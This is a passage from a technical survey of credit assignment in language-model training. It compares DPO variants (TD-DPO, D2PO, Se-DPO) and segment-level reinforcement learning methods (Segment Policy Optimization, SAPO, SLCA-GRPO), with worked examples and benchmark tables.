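Reinforcing the shared text may help because DPO can widen the margin while making both responses less likely, and this happens more easily when the responses are nearly identical. Hui Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and call it gradient entanglement.

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the dispreferred response, the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise each one fastest. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

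$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x) \approx c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $c$ is a positive number that includes the step size and DPO's weight. If the responses have little in common, the dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ may be close to zero, so the preferred response becomes more likely and the other less likely. If they share most of their words, their gradients point in similar directions and the dot product is large. Both responses become less likely whenever it lies between $\|g_w\|^2$ and $\|g_l\|^2$ and the preferred response has the smaller gradient.

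For example, a model with two parameters might have $g_w = (3, 1)$ and $g_l = (4, 0)$. The squared lengths are 10 and 16, and the dot product is 12. With $c = 0.1$, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.2 and the dispreferred one's by 0.4. The difference between them grows by 0.2, so the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred response.

The shared opening cancels in $g_w - g_l$, but the update can still make it less likely, because the probabilities of all the words depend on the same parameters. If both replies become less likely, the probability they give up can go to a third reply that nobody has judged. TD-DPO counteracts this directly by putting extra weight on the opening of the preferred reply.

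The therapy results don't show how the probabilities of both replies changed during training, but they do show how well the models predict the therapists' replies in a separate test set. The average negative log-probability of those replies rose from 2.25 after supervised training to 2.71 with DPO and 2.51 with TD-DPO. Both methods thus made good replies less likely, though TD-DPO did so by less.

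The risk remains when the two versions of a subtitle line share a prefix, because they can still be worded almost alike. Choosing versions with clearly different wording would reduce it. But when the pair consists of complete responses, different wording also makes the later prefixes less similar, which conflicts with the aim of keeping them similar.

### Weights based on position or on the model itself

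TD-DPO needs specially edited pairs to decide which tokens to emphasise. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and weights tokens by position. It multiplies the log-ratio of token $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, the token at position 100 has a weight of 0.37 and the one at position 300 has 0.05.

D2PO gives earlier tokens more weight because DPO changed the predictions of three models most at the beginning of a response. The models were also more confident about later tokens, which left less to improve. D2PO beat DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts.

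Discounting reduces the influence of the tokens most likely to follow different prefixes. It need not upset the cancellation of continuation values, provided that the judge's own reward is discounted in the same way. If $V_\gamma$ is the continuation value under that reward, the best model satisfies

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \beta\, \rho^*(y_t \mid p_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t - V_\gamma(x),$$

and $V_\gamma(x)$ is the same for both responses. The cost is the assumption that later tokens matter less. This may be reasonable for a chat reply whose opening determines its approach, but it would be a poor assumption for a proof with an error near the end.

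Shao and colleagues prove a bound on performance that reflects this tradeoff. As γ gets smaller, one term grows because the model ignores more of the later reward, and the other shrinks because errors have less time to build up. Some of the measured gain may also be unrelated to prefixes. Models trained with DPO tend to produce longer responses when the preferred responses in the data are longer, and discounting limits how much extra length can add to the total.

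*Se-DPO* instead derives its weights from the model being trained. A small network learns to combine the size of each token's log-ratio with the reference model's uncertainty at that token. A large log-ratio suggests that the token matters, while high uncertainty suggests that the log-ratio is noisy. The weights are rescaled to average 1 within each response.

These weights do prevent exact cancellation, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. After two responses diverge, their normalising terms depend on different prefixes and generally leave a remainder. In the two-line example, the best model's total margin should be 1, but it becomes 0.93 with weights of 1.5 for line 1 and 0.5 for line 2, and 1.07 with the weights reversed. The paper describes its loss as an approximation and limits the remainder by keeping the average weight fixed.

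In one experiment with Llama-3-8B, the approximation raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%, and on Arena-Hard from 36.2% to 43.3%. Calculating the weights once, early in training, and then freezing them gave only 41.2% and 38.3%. But on MT-Bench, where a language model rates conversations from 1 to 10, the approximation scored 6.9, compared with 8.2 for DPO and 7.9 for the model before preference training. The paper does not resolve this conflict between the benchmarks.

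### How much the shared prefix matters

None of these experiments compares its method with a version that uses shared prefixes. Their gains show that a developer can improve on DPO without resampling, but not how much resampling would add.

ADPO gained from having many separate losses even though nearly all its comparisons were mismatched, which suggests that the single σ was also a large part of DPO's problem in dubbing. But the tasks differ. A mathematical solution or a chat reply, like a vivid subtitle, can improve through a general shift in style, and a label on the whole response is a better guide to that shift than to the duration of each dubbed line.

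The mismatch should also matter more when later parts depend heavily on earlier ones. In HiPO, for example, the right final answer depends on the plan before it. A direct test would repeat the answer-only training with both answers written and scored after the same plan. If Qwen no longer lost 7 points, the different prefixes would be the likely cause of the loss. If it still did, training on the answer without the reasoning would be the more likely cause.

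## When a locally better segment makes later ones worse

Two versions of a segment that share a prefix can lead to different continuations. For example, a subtitle line that scores well by itself may leave an awkward fragment for the next line to finish. Labels based on local reward don't account for this, so training on them can make a model prefer the version that leads to the worse response.

Suppose that in the two-line example A earns 0.4 instead of 1, while everything else stays the same. B still earns 0, so a judge of single lines prefers A. But the reference model writes the better, short second line only 20% of the time after A, compared with 80% after B. Adding the continuation values reverses the order:

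| First line | Local reward | Continuation value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.295 | 0.695 |
| B | 0 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

The best model therefore lowers the probability of A from 50% to 46%. A per-line DPO loss would raise it to 60% if the labels came from a Bradley–Terry judge who saw only the first lines. SSPO always treats the candidate with the better local score as the preferred one, so it would keep raising A's probability until training stopped.

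A local label picks the right version when both candidates have the same continuation value, or when the gap in local reward exceeds any difference in continuation value that favours the locally worse candidate. That difference is 0.569 here, so A's lead was large enough when A earned 1, but a lead of 0.4 is too small.

How often a locally better segment harms later ones depends on the task. Each subtitle line translates its own source line, so its wording may not affect later lines much. But a translator can shorten one line by leaving a phrase for the next, and SSPO's label favors the shorter line even if the next one gets worse. This effect was probably small in the dubbing experiment, since the PPO baseline, which accounts for later lines, did worse than SSPO. The conflict can be severe in mathematics, where a correct calculation may be part of an approach that cannot work.

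Whether the local label is right also depends on β. At β = 0.1, A is worth 1.24 and B only 0.98, so the label is right again. With a smaller β, the model can learn to follow A with a short line almost every time, so it matters less that A makes the next line harder to write well.

### Completing the response from each candidate

To include these effects in the label, we can complete the response several times from each candidate, score the complete responses and prefer the candidate with the higher average. With completions from the reference model, A would average 0.6 and B 0.8. These plain averages are slightly lower than the totals in the table, but B's is still higher.

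A few completions can still produce the wrong ranking. In this example, one completion per candidate correctly ranks B above A 64% of the time. This rises to 80% with four completions and 87% with nine.

The amount of sampling grows with the length of the response. SSPO samples 20 candidates for each of 35 lines, or 700 lines per prompt. Completing the response nine times from every candidate would add about 107,000 lines, over 150 times as many. Comparing only two candidates per line this way would still add about 10,700.

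Labels of this kind can also go out of date, because they measure how well the model continues from each segment at the time of labelling. If training then taught the model to follow A with a short line 90% of the time, A would average 1.3, which is higher than any score B could get. A fixed set of preference pairs would still rank B above A. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new responses as the model changes.

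### Credit from the change in expected success

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses sampled completions in this way. Its method is reinforcement learning rather than a variant of DPO, so it has no preference pairs or Bradley–Terry model. The model writes solutions during training, and a program checks the final answers. Each segment's advantage then determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that segment's probability.

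The advantage is the expected reward after the segment minus the expected reward before it. In the earlier shopping problem, the model adds 12 and 30 and gets 32. Suppose we complete the solution nine times from each point:

| Point in the solution | Correct completions | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 6 of 9 | |
| After step 1, cost of the pens | 6 of 9 | 0 |
| After step 2, cost of the notebooks | 7 of 9 | +0.11 |
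| After step 3, the wrong total | 1 of 9 | −0.67 |
| After step 4, the final answer | wrong | −0.11 |

GRPO compares complete solutions, so it would give all four steps the same negative advantage, whereas this method assigns nearly all of it to step 3. The method subtracts the reward expected before each step, which accounts for how promising the preceding steps were, so it doesn't need a second version of the step for comparison.

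With nine completions, the standard error of each success rate can be as high as 0.17, so a small advantage like the +0.11 for step 2 could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that estimates from four or nine completions were accurate enough for training.

#### Where to cut

Estimating the expected reward after every token would take too much compute, so the method divides the solution at points where it could have gone another way. It counts the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9 and ends a segment after every fifth one. In one example, a woman sells 24 maple trees at $300 each, but the model writes 600 × 300. The model gave the 6 a probability below 0.9, so that token counts towards the five.

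The segments needn't be complete sentences or steps. On GSM8K, cutting after every second uncertain token worked slightly better than after every fifth and much better than after every hundredth. Cutting at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens also gave lower accuracy.

The update applies the advantage only to the uncertain tokens, and Guo and colleagues tested this mask on GRPO as well. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K for RhoMath, a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

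| Method | All tokens | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Segment Policy Optimization | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Segment advantages add 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it, so much of the improvement over ordinary GRPO is possible without estimating any segment's value.

#### Reusing the completions

A solution with three segments requires 18 completions from its two inner boundaries, plus nine from the problem. The basic method discards them all after estimating the success rates. This is practical for short solutions but takes too much computation for long ones, so Guo and colleagues also developed a version that arranges the samples in a tree.

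The model writes six openings for a problem, continues each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways, which makes 216 solutions. The value of a partial solution is the average value of its continuations. Its advantage is its value minus the average for the six versions that follow the same prefix. The comparison is fair because all six versions share a prefix, and it accounts for what comes after each one. If all six have the same value, their advantages are zero and they are left out of training.

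Sharing openings between solutions saves tokens. In the experiment with longer solutions, each segment in the first two levels had 600 tokens. If every solution reached the 2,048-token limit, the tree would require about 208,000 tokens, compared with 442,000 for 216 separate solutions. The value estimates are also more accurate for early segments, because an opening's value is estimated from 36 complete solutions and a second segment's from only six.

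Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with limits of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. On MATH500, accuracy depended heavily on how much room the model had in the test:

| Limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

At 32,000 tokens, the lead over GRPO is four problems out of 500. The model seems to have learned mainly to reach its answer sooner, and Guo and colleagues likewise suggest that precise credit assignment makes solutions more direct. Even an error-free digression lowers the expected reward after it, because it leaves fewer tokens to finish the solution.

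They also tried a loss closer to the theory of DPO. It trains the model until β times the log-ratio equals the estimated advantage, as it does for the best model. The model improved steadily under this loss but did not become as accurate as it did with the usual reinforcement learning update.

### Estimates without extra completions

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAPO, another reinforcement learning method. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. PPO trains its critic to make a prediction at every token, often in the middle of a thought, whereas SAPO trains its critic only at segment boundaries. SAPO needs no extra completions, though a critic is typically as large as the model itself.

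SAPO places its boundaries at the 30% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next, as measured by entropy. Gao and colleagues describe the resulting segments as coherent reasoning steps, but they are only about three tokens long on average.

SAPO credits a segment with the change in the critic's prediction from the segment's start to its end, plus the changes over later segments, each multiplied by a further factor of 0.99. The total is close to the actual outcome minus the prediction at the segment's start. It therefore includes some luck from later segments, but it depends less on the critic being accurate at the end of each segment.

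The PPO baseline uses a factor of 0.95 per token, so a change 100 tokens later counts for 0.6% of its size. In SAPO, 100 tokens are about 30 segments, and the same change counts for about 74%. The comparison with PPO therefore reflects this difference in settings as well as the use of segments.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and tested them on six benchmarks, including Geo3K. VC-PPO is a version of PPO with a better-calibrated critic.

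| Training | Geo3K, 3B model | Average, 3B model | Geo3K, 7B model | Average, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 30.2 | 42.6 | 37.9 |
| PPO | 21.8 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.4 |
| VC-PPO | 34.9 | 35.2 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 38.0 | 51.6 | 46.0 |
| SAPO | 46.3 | 40.2 | 52.8 | 46.9 |

SAPO's 24-point lead over PPO with the smaller model means little, because PPO made that model worse than before training. SAPO's lead over GRPO is more informative, and it averages less than a point with the larger model. GRPO did better than SAPO on DynaMath with both models.

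Tests of other boundaries cast doubt on the idea that segments should match reasoning steps. With the larger model, cutting at line breaks or numbered steps gave 41.6% on Geo3K, slightly below the untrained model. Cutting at low-probability tokens, as Segment Policy Optimization does, gave 44.4%. Numbered steps did best on the LogicVista benchmark, with 48.1% against 47.3% for entropy-based boundaries. SAPO's choice of boundaries clearly matters, but its success on Geo3K doesn't come from finding where reasoning steps begin and end.

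Gao and colleagues report scores on text-only mathematics several points higher than Segment Policy Optimization's. They took the competing results from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the gradient of a reward model, rather than completions or a critic, to estimate how small changes at each token would affect the score. One backward pass covers the whole response. With token weights based on these estimates, GRPO achieved higher average scores on four measures of chat quality. But the calculation holds the rest of the response fixed, so it can't detect that a different first line would have led to a different second line. It therefore doesn't solve the problem in the two-line example.

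### When later scores mislead

In *SLCA-GRPO*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for blocking credit between segments. They study agents that call software tools, such as an order search, and then write a summary for the user. In one example, a customer asks where an order is. The agent requests the order's full history instead of its current status but still finds the right delivery time. In another, the agent retrieves the correct refund policy and then misreports it.

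GRPO adds the score for the tool calls to the score for the summary and gives every token in the response the same advantage. It can therefore reward the unsuitable call in the first example and penalise the correct calls in the second. For example, if the two scores vary equally, a response whose tool score is one standard deviation below average and whose summary score is two above gets a positive advantage, so training makes its poor tool calls more likely.

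SLCA-GRPO, also a reinforcement learning method, keeps the tool and summary scores separate. The agent produces 16 responses to each request. The method compares their tool scores with one another and applies the result only to the tool calls, then does the same for the summaries. This requires no additional samples.

Zhan and colleagues tested each direction of credit separately with a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured the percentage of test requests with nearly perfect tool calls and performance on τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company.

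| Tool calls learn from | Summary learns from | Tool calls nearly perfect | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool score | Summary score | 79.1 | 41.0 |
| Both scores | Summary score | 77.2 | 34.0 |
| Tool score | Both scores | 79.0 | 41.4 |
| Both scores | Both scores | 78.3 | 37.4 |

Ordinary GRPO scored 76.6 and 31.9. Letting the summary score reach the tool calls lowered the τ²-Bench result by 7 points, while letting the tool-call score reach the summary did almost no harm. These results are averages over three runs, and the 7-point drop is large compared with the variation between runs. But the advantage over GRPO is uneven. It was only 1.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter model, and with the 7-billion-parameter model the score on airline tasks fell from 33.8 to 28.3.

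Crediting tool calls with the summary's score did the damage, which seems to contradict the case for continuation value. Tool calls affect the summary, so its score should help to judge them, whereas the summary can't change calls that the agent has already made.

Zhan and colleagues attribute this to noise. A summary's score depends partly on what the tools returned and partly on how well the agent happened to write the summary. The average score of many summaries written after the same tool calls would measure how useful the calls were. The difference between one summary's score and that average is luck, and the calls shouldn't be credited or penalized for it. GRPO usually has only one summary for each set of calls, so it can't separate the calls' usefulness from luck. A judge who ranks lines A and B after a single completion of each has the same problem, and gets the order wrong 36% of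 the time.

SLCA-GRPO removes the useful information along with the luck. This loss is tolerable because the tool score compares the agent's calls with reference calls that retrieve the right information, so it already reflects much of what the calls contribute to the summary. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the tool score with a judge's verdict on whether the agent had solved the request, SLCA-GRPO still beat GRPO on τ²-Bench, by 30.2 to 25.5, but both methods did worse than they had with the more detailed tool score.

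Blocking credit therefore works well when the local score is accurate and the later score is mostly noise, but poorly when the local score misses a large effect on later segments, as it does for line A. Averaging is then a better way to reduce the noise. Although Zhan and colleagues did not try it, an agent could write nine summaries after each set of tool calls, which would cut the variance due to luck to a ninth. This should take less compute than repeating the whole response, because the summary comes last.

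Writing several summaries after the same tool calls would also correct an unfair comparison that remains in SLCA-GRPO. Its 16 summaries follow different tool results, so a good summary of poor results can score lower than a careless summary of complete ones. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that comparing only summaries that follow the same results would leave very small groups.

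SLCA-GRPO gives every call in the tool segment the same credit, even when the first call is useful and the second is faulty. Segment Policy Optimization could distinguish them by completing the task from each call, but no one has yet combined the two methods. Some tasks, such as negotiating a price, also have no reference answers to provide an accurate local score.
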